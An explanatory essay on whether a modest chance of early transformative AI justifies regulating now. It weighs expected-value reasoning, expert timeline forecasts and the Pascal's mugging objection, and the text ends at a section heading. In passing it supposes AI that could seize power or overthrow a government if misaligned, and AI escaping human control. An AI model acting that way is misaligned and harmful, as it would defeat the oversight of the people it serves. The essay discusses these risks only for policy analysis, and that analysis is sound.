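# Does a Small Chance of Early Transformative AI Justify Too Much Regulation? Three Objections and the Replies

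## What is the early-arrival argument for regulating AI now?

The early-arrival argument is that a modest probability of transformative AI arriving soon is reason enough for governments to regulate AI now. Transformative AI means AI able to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. Most arguments for regulating a technology are based on harm it has done or will probably do, but this one is based on an event that its own supporters may think unlikely in the next few years. They argue that governments should act anyway because the possible loss is so large and governments are slow. They regard this as ordinary prudence, like insuring a house. Critics say the same reasoning would justify almost any rule.

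### The claim that regulation is premature

The early-arrival argument began as a reply to the premature-regulation argument, which holds that rules should wait because advanced AI is far off or too poorly understood to regulate well. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, described the old form of the dispute in an April 2025 essay, *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. ("Timelines" are forecasts of how long advanced AI will take.) Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines saw a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. They wanted more safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build, and better security against model theft. This could take years or decades, so they wanted to start at once. People with long timelines saw no evidence that AI would get very advanced in the next 30 years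 or so, and preferred to work on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. Toner thinks both positions made sense at the time.

Distance and ignorance are separate complaints, though people often make them in one breath. Someone can expect advanced AI next year and still doubt that any legislature knows what to require of it. The early-arrival argument deals with distance. Its supporters grant that advanced AI may well be decades away and deny that this settles when to begin. In steps, the argument runs:

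1. Effective rules take years to build. A legislature must pass them, an agency must hire people who can apply them, and somebody must invent the tests and standards on which they depend.
2. Transformative AI may arrive with less warning than that.
3. Unless governments start early, then, there is a real probability, perhaps a modest one, that it arrives before the rules do.
4. An arrival without rules carries some probability of catastrophe, and rules would remove part of that risk.
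5. The catastrophe would be so large that removing part of the risk is worth more than the extra cost of starting now.
6. Governments should therefore start now.

History gives premise 1 some support. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use tobacco as one of their lessons for AI. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The US Surgeon General formally made the link in 1964. The first regulation came in 1966, twelve years after the 1954 study, and required only a single line of warning on the packet. But this is one case, in which companies worked hard to cause the delay, and Bommasani and colleagues say outright that they do not assume AI companies have the same motives. The case shows that the lag can be long, but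 not how long it would be for AI.

Premise 2 is weaker. Its best-known statement is the "evidence dilemma", which Bommasani and colleagues quote from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for better evidence, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to act, for instance after a sudden leap in capabilities. The argument's urgency depends largely on the possibility of such leaps. If AI improves in visible steps, a government can watch its progress and act at the right time, so there is much less reason to hurry.

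### The argument as an inequality

The premises amount to a comparison of expected values, where an expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A government should act now if

**p × q × r × L > C**

where

- *p* is the probability that transformative AI arrives before rules would otherwise exist;
- *q* is the probability of catastrophe given such an arrival;
- *r* is the share of that risk that the rules would remove;
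- *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens;
- *C* is the extra cost of acting now instead of later.

Early rules lower the probability of a catastrophe from early arrival, from p × q to p × q × (1 − r). Multiplying the difference, p × q × r, by L gives the left side, which is the expected loss that early rules avoid.

C is only the extra cost of regulating early, because a government that intends to regulate eventually will impose most of the costs of its rules either way. It covers the additional years of compliance for firms, useful products that come late or never, and the damage from rules that lawmakers wrote before they understood the technology.

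The value of p depends on a government's own timetable as well as on AI. If a country on its present course would have working rules in 2036, p is the probability that transformative AI arrives before 2036, whatever year the forecaster thinks most likely. A law that takes three years to have any effect does nothing about an arrival next year, even if work on it starts today, so anyone using the inequality has to lower r to allow for this. The possibility of very early arrival is therefore a reason to adopt measures that work fast, but it gives little support to creating a large new agency.

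Much of the dispute over the early-arrival argument comes from confusing p with q. Nearly all public forecasts are of p, or something close to it. They give the chance that a certain kind of AI will exist by a certain year, not the chance of a disaster. Someone who accepts a 20% chance of early arrival, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it happens, puts the chance of an early catastrophe at 0.2%. An opponent who mistakes the 20% for the chance of extinction will find the figure absurd, while a supporter who makes the same mistake will find the case for drastic rules overwhelming. Critics who dismiss the whole argument as a bet on a tiny probability may have a point about q but be badly wrong about p.

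Both p and q also depend on the definition of transformative AI. Defining it as AI that could seize power from humanity gives a lower p and a higher q than defining it as AI that can do office work at a reasonable price. Multiplying one forecaster's p by another's q therefore makes sense only if both had the same event in mind, and often they did not.

In these terms, the premature-regulation argument has two parts. "Far off" means that p is close to zero. "Too poorly understood" means that r is small and C is large, because people who do not understand a technology write rules that fail to address the danger and restrict something else instead. The early-arrival argument addresses only p. A 20% chance of arrival within five years does not make anybody better at writing rules, so the objection about ignorance needs a separate answer.

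### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on catastrophic risk, made the argument most fully in *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Ord objects to treating timelines as a contest between a short camp and a long camp. Very well-informed people disagree about the date, so anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that their own judgment is better than that of most of these experts. Many of the experts are also unsure, with forecasts that span decades. Ord concludes that nearly everyone should spread their probability over a broad range of dates and plan for the whole range.

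Ord then describes two mistakes he thinks are common in policy. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever timeline is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts find that outcome credible too. The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty clears. Ord expects it to last until the events are already happening, so waiting would leave only knee-jerk responses.

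The volcano analogy illustrates p well but is misleading about q. When a volcano erupts beside a town, the eruption is the catastrophe, so a 20% chance of an eruption is close to a 20% chance of catastrophe. Transformative AI, however, could arrive and go well. The town would also lose nothing if the volcano never erupted, whereas delaying a technology that might double the pace of science is a real loss that belongs in C. The analogy does establish Ord's modest point that a one-in-five chance of something momentous should not be treated as zero in planning.

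He recommends hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into early-arrival scenarios than their probability alone would warrant, because the world would be least prepared for them. He urges governments, civil society and academics to do this. He does not say what law they should pass, and a government could hedge without regulating anyone, for example by hiring experts or rehearsing an emergency. To conclude from his argument that governments should regulate AI, a reader still has to supply values for r and C.

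Ord is almost as worried about the opposite error. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone from hedging against early arrival to betting on it. If transformative AI comes in 2035, the president will be someone chosen two elections from now, and the technology may come from companies that do not lead today. China may have a stronger chip industry by then, because American export controls gave it a reason to build one. Unemployment could be in double digits, and the public could feel quite differently about regulation. Plans tailored to today's firms and politicians would work badly in that world, and people would have stopped listening to those who staked their reputations on an early date.

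Ord supports this with a calculation about a new book, which takes about five years to have an effect, counting the writing, the publishing and the wait for readers. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same calculation applies to a regulator that takes five years to build. On Ord's figures, early arrival is a reason to add some fast measures but not to abandon slow ones.

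### How "long" timelines became short

The claim that advanced AI is far off has lost much of its support. Toner recalls a 2016 post that spent 8,500 words defending the then-bold claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. According to Ord's summary of Toner's essay, many of the staunch defenders of long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to count as a short timeline. Ord also cites a graph by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in which the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period.

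Preparing for transformative AI takes years or decades by anyone's estimate. The view that it won't arrive before 2040 once seemed radical and now counts as sceptical, but even 2040 is near enough to justify starting now on anything that needs a decade. A sceptic can still object that nobody yet knows what to build.

One reader of Toner's essay objected that timelines have shortened mainly among people in technology circles, and reported that a room of computational physicists had recently laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them. The physicists' reaction is poor evidence about AI, but the objection is fair, because the forecasters in the headlines are a small and closely connected group, and larger panels give later dates.

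### An official use of the reasoning

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked three academics to lead a study of what the state should do instead. Bommasani and colleagues published the resulting report in June 2025. They endorse no particular law and give no probability of their own. On the less proven dangers, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems, they note that some experts think the risks are decades away while others expect society-scale harm within months. They argue that the chance to set up good rules may not last. They are unsure whether the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, but write that if they are, the costs of inaction now are "extremely high".

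The argument's main example is the internet. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and security came late. Researchers were documenting computer crime and weak operating systems by the mid-1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a worm that was meant to count the machines on the network but disabled or compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Governments dealt with the incident but left the design alone, and by the time the network was commercial, its flaws were very hard to remove. The case is decent evidence that early choices are hard to undo, but weaker evidence for acting hastily when surprised, since there had been warnings for more than ten years before the worm and the failure was ignoring them.

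Bommasani and colleagues also argue that policy need not wait for observed harm, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably what it would do. Physicists could make that prediction because they had a tested theory of the bomb. But the report contains no comparable theory of what an advanced AI system would do, and it describes the science of evaluating AI as immature.

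The sentence about the costs of inaction leaves out p and q. Costs that are extremely high *if* the pessimists are right may still be small once multiplied by the chance that they are right. The same could be said of any sufficiently frightening story. The California report avoids recommending drastic action on this basis because its remedies are mostly ways of finding things out, such as disclosure by developers, access for outside testers and incident reporting. These remedies answer the complaint about ignorance, which the early-arrival argument does not, because rules that produce knowledge cost relatively little and raise the r of later rules.

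### How large the early tail is now

The tail probability is the probability at the outer end of a forecast, in this case the chance that transformative AI arrives unusually early. Estimates vary widely, partly because forecasters have different events in mind.

Ord forecasts when AI will both be able to take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that this happens within five years, and his median date is 2038. He thinks there is an 80% chance that it happens between 3 and 100 years from the time of his forecast.

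Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the distribution that Ord reproduces, the most likely year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The distribution puts a 28% chance on arrival during the current presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on any later time.

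AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median forecast as 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 by August, and December 2030 in January 2026. In August 2026, the group reported slightly earlier dates in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) and clarified that its forecasts assume work proceeds as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. That assumption fits the inequality fairly well, since p is meant to be the chance of arrival without rules. But it makes p too high if something else, such as a financial crash, would have slowed the work anyway.

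A much larger group is more cautious. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's survey of April and May 2026. Panel members estimated when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050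 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, though medians from separate questions do not strictly multiply. Another question in the same survey comes closer to transformative AI as defined above. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to an effect like that of agriculture and another 11% to one like the rise of humans itself. The panel therefore gave a 35% chance to a change of civilisation within fourteen years, even though its median date for AGI is 2050. Many of these experts seem to expect AI to transform the world before it can do every office job.

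Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarised a debate of 27 November between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher known for long timelines. They discussed the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil put it at around 20%, while keeping a median of 2040 for full automation. By Patel's account, they agreed that the gap between them was not huge and that society needs a serious plan on either figure. This illustrates the early-arrival argument, because they reached the same conclusion even though their estimates of p differed by a factor of more than two.

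The LEAP experts, Ord and Erdil all give a probability of roughly one in five, but the LEAP experts' figure covers the next thirteen years, Ord's the next five and Erdil's little more than the next two. The comparison is loose because the events differ, but it shows that the phrase "a modest chance of early arrival" conveys little without a date and a definition.

Some forecasters no longer consider early arrival unlikely. Kokotajlo's figure makes it more likely than not. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years.

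Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave an even shorter timeline. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he estimated a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would arrive within a year. If that yearly chance held steady, the cumulative chance would pass one half within two years.

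People who hold such views do not need the early-arrival argument in its original form. They can argue for rules as they would for protection against any probable danger, and their disagreement with critics is then about q and r. The argument still matters for everyone who finds the LEAP panel's dates more believable, probably including most legislators.

The early-arrival argument faces three objections. First, it may be a Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to compel an absurd choice, so that a large enough L would justify almost any rule. Second, early rules may entrench incumbents, the AI developers already ahead, by making it harder for new or small companies to challenge them, which would make C larger than it looks. Third, forecasts of unlikely events may be poorly calibrated, with stated probabilities so far from how often the events happen that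 no estimate of p or q can support a costly policy.

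## Is acting on a small chance of early arrival a Pascal's mugging?

Some forecasters give early arrival a one-in-five chance, which is not minuscule. But that doesn't settle whether the early-arrival argument is a Pascal's mugging, because the puzzle behind that charge concerns a number other than p, the probability of early arrival.

### From the wager to the mugging

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably does not exist. A believer gains an eternity of happiness if God exists and gives up only some worldly pleasures if not. An infinite gain multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so belief has the higher expected value.

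The usual answer to Pascal's wager is that for every god who rewards believers, one can imagine another who rewards only atheists, and since all these rewards are infinite, none outweighs the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) avoids this answer by replacing infinity with a very large finite number. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3, which is still far smaller than the number in the threat, is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with 7,625,597,484,987 layers.

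A number like 3↑↑↑↑3 is vast but very short to write down. In the formal theory of evidence that Yudkowsky had in mind, a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer. An extra arrow lengthens the description only slightly, so the probability falls by a modest factor while the number of victims grows enormously. The expected loss therefore rises with every arrow. Finite numbers also need not cancel out as infinite ones do. If paying is even slightly more likely to save those people than to kill them, that difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 outweighs everything else in the world. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would pay. He had no solution, but said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

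In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned the puzzle into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, and offers to come back tomorrow with 100. Pascal gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the mugger raises the offer to 20,000 livres, 2,000 times what the wallet holds. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man is much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100. He can keep refusing as long as the probability he assigns falls faster than the promised amount rises.

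The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can grant any finite amount of happiness. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has these powers and will keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. His mistake is to give a single probability that does not depend on the size of the promise. If the wallet is worth one happy day, a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days makes the trade exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is an expected 100 days in exchange for a wallet worth one, and Pascal hands it over.

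### The objection at its strongest

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) warn governments against this kind of reasoning. They write that some people give extinction an unfathomably large negative value because it would prevent all the lives that might follow, which would make preventing it everyone's top priority all the time. They think the problem remains even if one counts only people alive today. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk has such a high expected loss that governments would have to consider "draconian measures" such as stopping AI development. They think it would be very unwise to do this based on a risk estimate that no method supports.

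Their complaint about method fits Bostrom's story better than the size of the probability does. Pascal gives a figure without measuring anything, because the mugger insists on one, and must then act on it. A researcher is in a similar position when a journalist presses for a "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. And if the possible loss is big enough, the figure hardly matters. A government that would ban something at a 10% chance of catastrophe would also ban it at 0.1%, so no evidence that merely lowered the estimate could change its mind.

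The same reasoning also applies to everything else. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with figures from research on extinction. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for its remaining billion habitable years, about ten quadrillion people will live in the future. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is about to release a deadly plague, and that the brewery that makes his beer is also developing the only vaccine but is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and the brewery story one in a million. By his own figures, buying the stranger a pint saves an expected ten lives.

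Then the stranger points out that no mugger is necessary. Driving to one shop instead of another slightly changes the chance of hitting a diplomat who is on the way to sign a peace treaty. The descendant replies that he could tell an equally silly story about the other shop, but nothing guarantees that the two risks are exactly equal, and any difference is enough to decide where he buys his groceries. Critics fear that the early-arrival argument would justify almost any rule in the same way, because somebody can always describe how a law, or its repeal, would save the world.

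### Three probabilities

Supporters of regulation usually reply that the risk from AI is large. That may be true, but the argument involves three probabilities, and people often defend one when critics have attacked another.

- **The baseline risk** is the chance that the catastrophe happens if nobody does anything more about it. For early arrival, this is p × q.
- **The chance of making a difference** is the chance that a particular action averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. For an early law, this is p × q × r.
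- **The chance of a vast future** is the chance that astronomical numbers of people will live if humanity survives. It affects L, the size of the loss.

A high baseline risk doesn't show that a proposal to reduce it isn't a Pascal's mugging. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everybody to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley says he can make it land heads if you give him your wallet. You think this fantastically unlikely. He replies that you can't accuse him of a Pascal's mugging, since the chance of hell is 50%. He is right about the 50%, but that is no reason to pay him, because you would be paying for his influence over the coin. Likewise, a p(doom) of 10% or 50% doesn't support a particular AI law until somebody shows that the law would change the outcome. Critics also confuse baseline risk with influence over the outcome when they call AI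 safety a mugging because they think the baseline risk is low.

Forecasts of doom are an awkward starting point for estimating what a law would do. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasted AI with asteroids, for which one can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline. Companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions, so a forecast of catastrophe assumes some unstated amount of prevention. The reader's conclusion that this makes the probabilistic approach useless seems too strong, since forecasters can state their assumptions, as the AI Futures Project did when it said that its dates assume no government slowdown. But the reader is right that p(doom) alone gives no information about r.

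The early-arrival argument is most likely to become a real mugging when it relies on the chance of a vast future. On Balfour's figure of ten quadrillion future people, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one per cent is worth 100 million lives, and assuming a bigger future makes it worth even more. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticises the habit of assuming ever bigger futures. It quotes an argument that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of exponential growth in happy minds would raise the expected population far above 10^52. This repeats the mugger's last move, since anyone making the argument can choose as large a payoff as they like.

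A high baseline risk weakens this argument. Balfour's Pascal objects that even if the pint averts this plague, humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later from another cause, which cuts the pint's value by a factor of about 100. Anyone who believes both that extinction is very likely and that the future is astronomically valuable has to explain why the danger will pass.

The early-arrival argument doesn't need to count the vast number of people who might live in the future. About eight billion people are alive today, so a one-in-a-million chance of saving them all is worth 8,000 lives in expectation. That is a lot, but not enough to outweigh every possible drawback.

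### When the actor is a government

A single person has little influence over how AI turns out, though perhaps not as little as the comparison with a mugging suggests. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving this century, more work on safety has a 30% chance of solving the problem, and a team of five researchers contributes 1% of that. The team then has a 0.03% chance of making the difference, or roughly 1 in 17,000 for each member. These inputs may well be too high, but their product would have to be 60 times too high before one researcher's share fell to 1 in a million.

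A legislature can do much more than a researcher, because its laws bind every developer in the country. In the table, p is 20% throughout and the other two numbers vary. The values are only illustrations, because nobody has measured r for any AI law.

| Case | q (catastrophe, given early arrival) | r (share of risk removed) | Chance that the law averts catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried government, effective law | 10% | 10% | 1 in 500 |
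| Sceptical government, effective law | 1% | 10% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Sceptical government, weak law | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| Very sceptical government, token law | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1 in 50 million |

Even people who worry little about AI mostly end up in the upper rows if they think a law would work. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which had 169 participants, both experts and superforecasters, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. A law that removed a tenth of this risk would have about a 1 in 2,600 chance of preventing extinction. If only a tenth of the risk came from early arrival, and the law removed just a thousandth of that part, the chance would be about 1 in 2.6 million. So whether passing a law is ordinary prudence or giving in to a mugging depends mostly on r. For a small country with no leading AI developers,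 r may be close to zero however strict the law is. If a law makes catastrophe more likely, r is negative, and that possibility should be counted among the harms of regulating.

Because governments face many risks, they also have a reason to follow expected value that a gambler with a single bet lacks. If a state takes 1,000 precautions against unrelated disasters, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing one, it will probably prevent at least one disaster. If each chance were 1 in 10 quadrillion, the state would almost certainly spend money on precautions for its entire existence without preventing any.

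Governments are also worse placed than individuals to act on a long shot, because a legislature restricts other people, while someone who devotes a career to one spends their own time. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that this matters most when the burdens fall unevenly. For example, a ban on open releases of AI models would hurt the people and companies that benefit from them. This objection would be serious even if the risk were 10%, so it is separate from the worry about Pascal's mugging.

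The standard is also very demanding, since governments prepare for wars and pandemics based on judgements that many reasonable people dispute. A duty to report safety tests needs much less justification than a ban.

### Is one in a million too small to matter?

Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, proposes that nobody should raise the mugging objection to risks of one in a million or higher, because people routinely act against risks of between 1 in 1,000 and one in a million and regard this as reasonable prudence. Lewis calls this threshold very conservative and leaves open where the true boundary lies, though one in ten billion seems reasonably Pascalian to Lewis and 1 in 100 definitely does not.

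The main example is aviation, where a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours. Airlines nevertheless use aircraft that can land on the remaining engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. Lewis estimates that engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, and each precaution removes only part of that risk. Building collapses are about as rare, at perhaps one or fewer per million structures per year, and people still admire a thorough building inspector.

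Asteroid defence is a closer match for AI policy, because it is a public effort to prevent a global catastrophe that has never happened to humans. Lewis puts the chance of a "planet killer" between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Astronomers have searched for such objects for decades, and space agencies have recently tested ways to deflect one. Voters also act on small chances. One voter's chance of deciding an election is roughly between 1 and 10 divided by the number of voters, so in an electorate of much more than ten million it falls below the threshold. If chances that small should be ignored, nobody in a large country could justify voting by its effect on the result.

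Lewis's figures are rough estimates of how often accidents happen, not limits set by a regulator. They also reflect the precautions people actually take, which may be excessive. Lewis accepts that slightly laxer airline safety might be worth an extra disaster or two a year. But in that case airlines are spending too much on safety, which is an ordinary cost-benefit mistake rather than a Pascal's mugging.

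Critics answer that these industries have data on their risks. Engineers have counted engine failures over millions of flights, whereas there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that even asteroid risk can be estimated from data. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. *An epistemic defense of rounding down*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes a low objective chance, which is a fact about how often something happens, from a low subjective credence, which reflects uncertainty about what the world is like. One could consistently take the first seriously and ignore the second.

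The lack of data is a good reason to distrust a figure of 1%, but it does not show that the risk is tiny. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should act as if it is about 0.5%. This would be a Pascal's mugging only if they were nearly certain that the higher estimate is wrong, and the lack of data does not justify that certainty. How much weight the forecasts deserve depends on how well calibrated they are.

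A weakness of the industrial comparison that critics mention less often is that a pre-flight briefing costs almost nothing, while a ban on training large AI models would cost a great deal. People's willingness to take cheap precautions against one-in-a-million risks is no evidence that they would accept expensive ones. A government can use Lewis's threshold to decide which risks to include in its calculation, but not how much cost to accept to reduce them.

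### Why not ignore tiny probabilities?

The simplest response to the problem of tiny probabilities is to treat them as zero. Bradley Monton defends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people who always maximise expected value will in some situations needlessly end up poor and close to death. Philosophers call the policy Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. Monton's cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. A government that adopted this cut-off would still have to consider every row of the table above, including the token law.

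Whether a risk falls below a cut-off depends on how it is sliced. By Lewis's estimate, crossing a British road once without looking both ways carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. A pedestrian who ignored every risk below 1 in 100,000 would never look, and over some 30,000 crossings in a lifetime the risk would add up to about one in five. Opponents of an AI bill could likewise dismiss it clause by clause, since each clause may have a negligible chance of averting a catastrophe even if the whole bill does not. Supporters could overstate the bill's chance by crediting it with the combined effect of every safety measure in the world. Lewis suggests that a risk deserves attention if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of slicing it. For a legislature, the natural slice is the bill it is voting on, since that is what it can pass or reject.

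*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2023) raises a deeper difficulty. In its example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%, and you accept. He keeps offering trades, and each new ticket is worth ten times as many years but has only 99.9% of the previous ticket's chance of working. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night. Every trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first.

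Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must accept one of three unattractive positions:

- **Recklessness:** for any certain good, however great, there is a big enough prize that an arbitrarily small chance of it is better.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- **Intransitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

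Ignoring small probabilities is a form of timidity, and Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity can have strange results. Suppose one raffle offers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A second raffle has the same chance of winning but saves 10,000 lives, except that in 1% of wins its machinery fails and it saves 999. The second raffle is plainly better. Each further step multiplies the lives saved by ten and saves one fewer person when the machinery fails. After 1,000 steps in all, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and saves nobody when the machinery fails. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original raffle, even though each step was an obvious improvement.

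Discounting small probabilities also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold, so a strict discounter would have to ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ordering the outcomes from best to worst and ignoring only the extreme ends. But Pietro Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this sort either leads to reckless choices again or produces circular preferences. Ignoring the extremes would also be odd for safety policy, because catastrophes are at the worst end.

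Some philosophers therefore accept recklessness, also called fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems absurd but argues that the alternatives are worse. On his account, people who reject fanaticism must, for instance, let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

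Wilkinson also gives evidence that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. Jurors are as likely to convict when a fingerprint match has a 1 in 100 chance of being a false positive as when the chance is 1 in a million. Many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and subjects in another study would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These findings matter more for AI policy than the malaria case does, because if people tend to treat 1% as zero, their feeling that a 1% risk from AI is negligible is poor evidence that the risk can be ignored.

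Some positions lie in between. According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney thinks sceptics of fanaticism should prefer "permissivism", on which preferences are incomplete and reason requires neither the long shot nor the safe option. Patrick Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* rejects probability as the sole test. It compares the magical mugger with a warlord who, in return for some pocket change, will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Both are long shots, but only the snow fits our understanding of the world. Kaczmarek thinks people may ignore an outcome that could happen only under theories of the world they scarcely believe.

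An AI catastrophe is more like the snow. It wouldn't break any law of nature, and the LEAP experts take the prospect of AI transforming civilisation by 2040 seriously. Particular stories about how a catastrophe would unfold can still be outlandish. But Yudkowsky pointed out in a later essay, *Pascal's Muggle*, that a rule against taking enormous claims seriously would make it impossible to learn from evidence. Someone who gave the mugger's claim a small enough probability would have to keep disbelieving it even after the mugger snapped his fingers and a giant silhouette appeared.

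### Which versions are muggings?

The usual probability estimates for early transformative AI are many orders of magnitude higher than those in the cases philosophers disagree about, so governments do not have to wait for them to settle the dispute. A practical test is to divide the estimate by 1,000 and see whether the conclusion changes. If a campaigner would still demand the same ban because the future might contain 10^52 people, the demand does not depend on the probability and the objection succeeds. Someone who accepts fanaticism, as Wilkinson does, could still defend the demand in theory, but a legislature that accepted it would have no way to refuse the next person who claimed that even more was at stake.

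The objection also defeats arguments that go straight from a high p(doom) to a particular law. They resemble the stranger's sales pitch about the coin, and they can succeed only if a supporter explains how the law would reduce the risk. Even with that explanation, the argument for a token law in a country with no influence over AI development may fail.

The Pascal's mugging objection does not apply to the version of the argument in which p, q and r are all ordinary numbers and L covers only people alive today. With the values in the table's second row, an early law has a 1 in 5,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. If that catastrophe would kill everyone, the law saves 1.6 million lives in expectation. If the probability were 1,000 times smaller, the law would save 1,600 lives in expectation, which might justify a reporting requirement but not a ban on AI development. Both evidence and the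 cost of the law can change this argument's conclusion.

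## How much regulation would ordinary cost-benefit analysis support?

When the US Department of Transportation considers a safety rule for cars, its economists estimate how many lives the rule would save, put a dollar value on them and compare the total with the cost. The same method can test the early-arrival argument. The method works even without counting future generations, which removes the astronomical payoffs that make a Pascal's mugging possible.

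### The value of a statistical life

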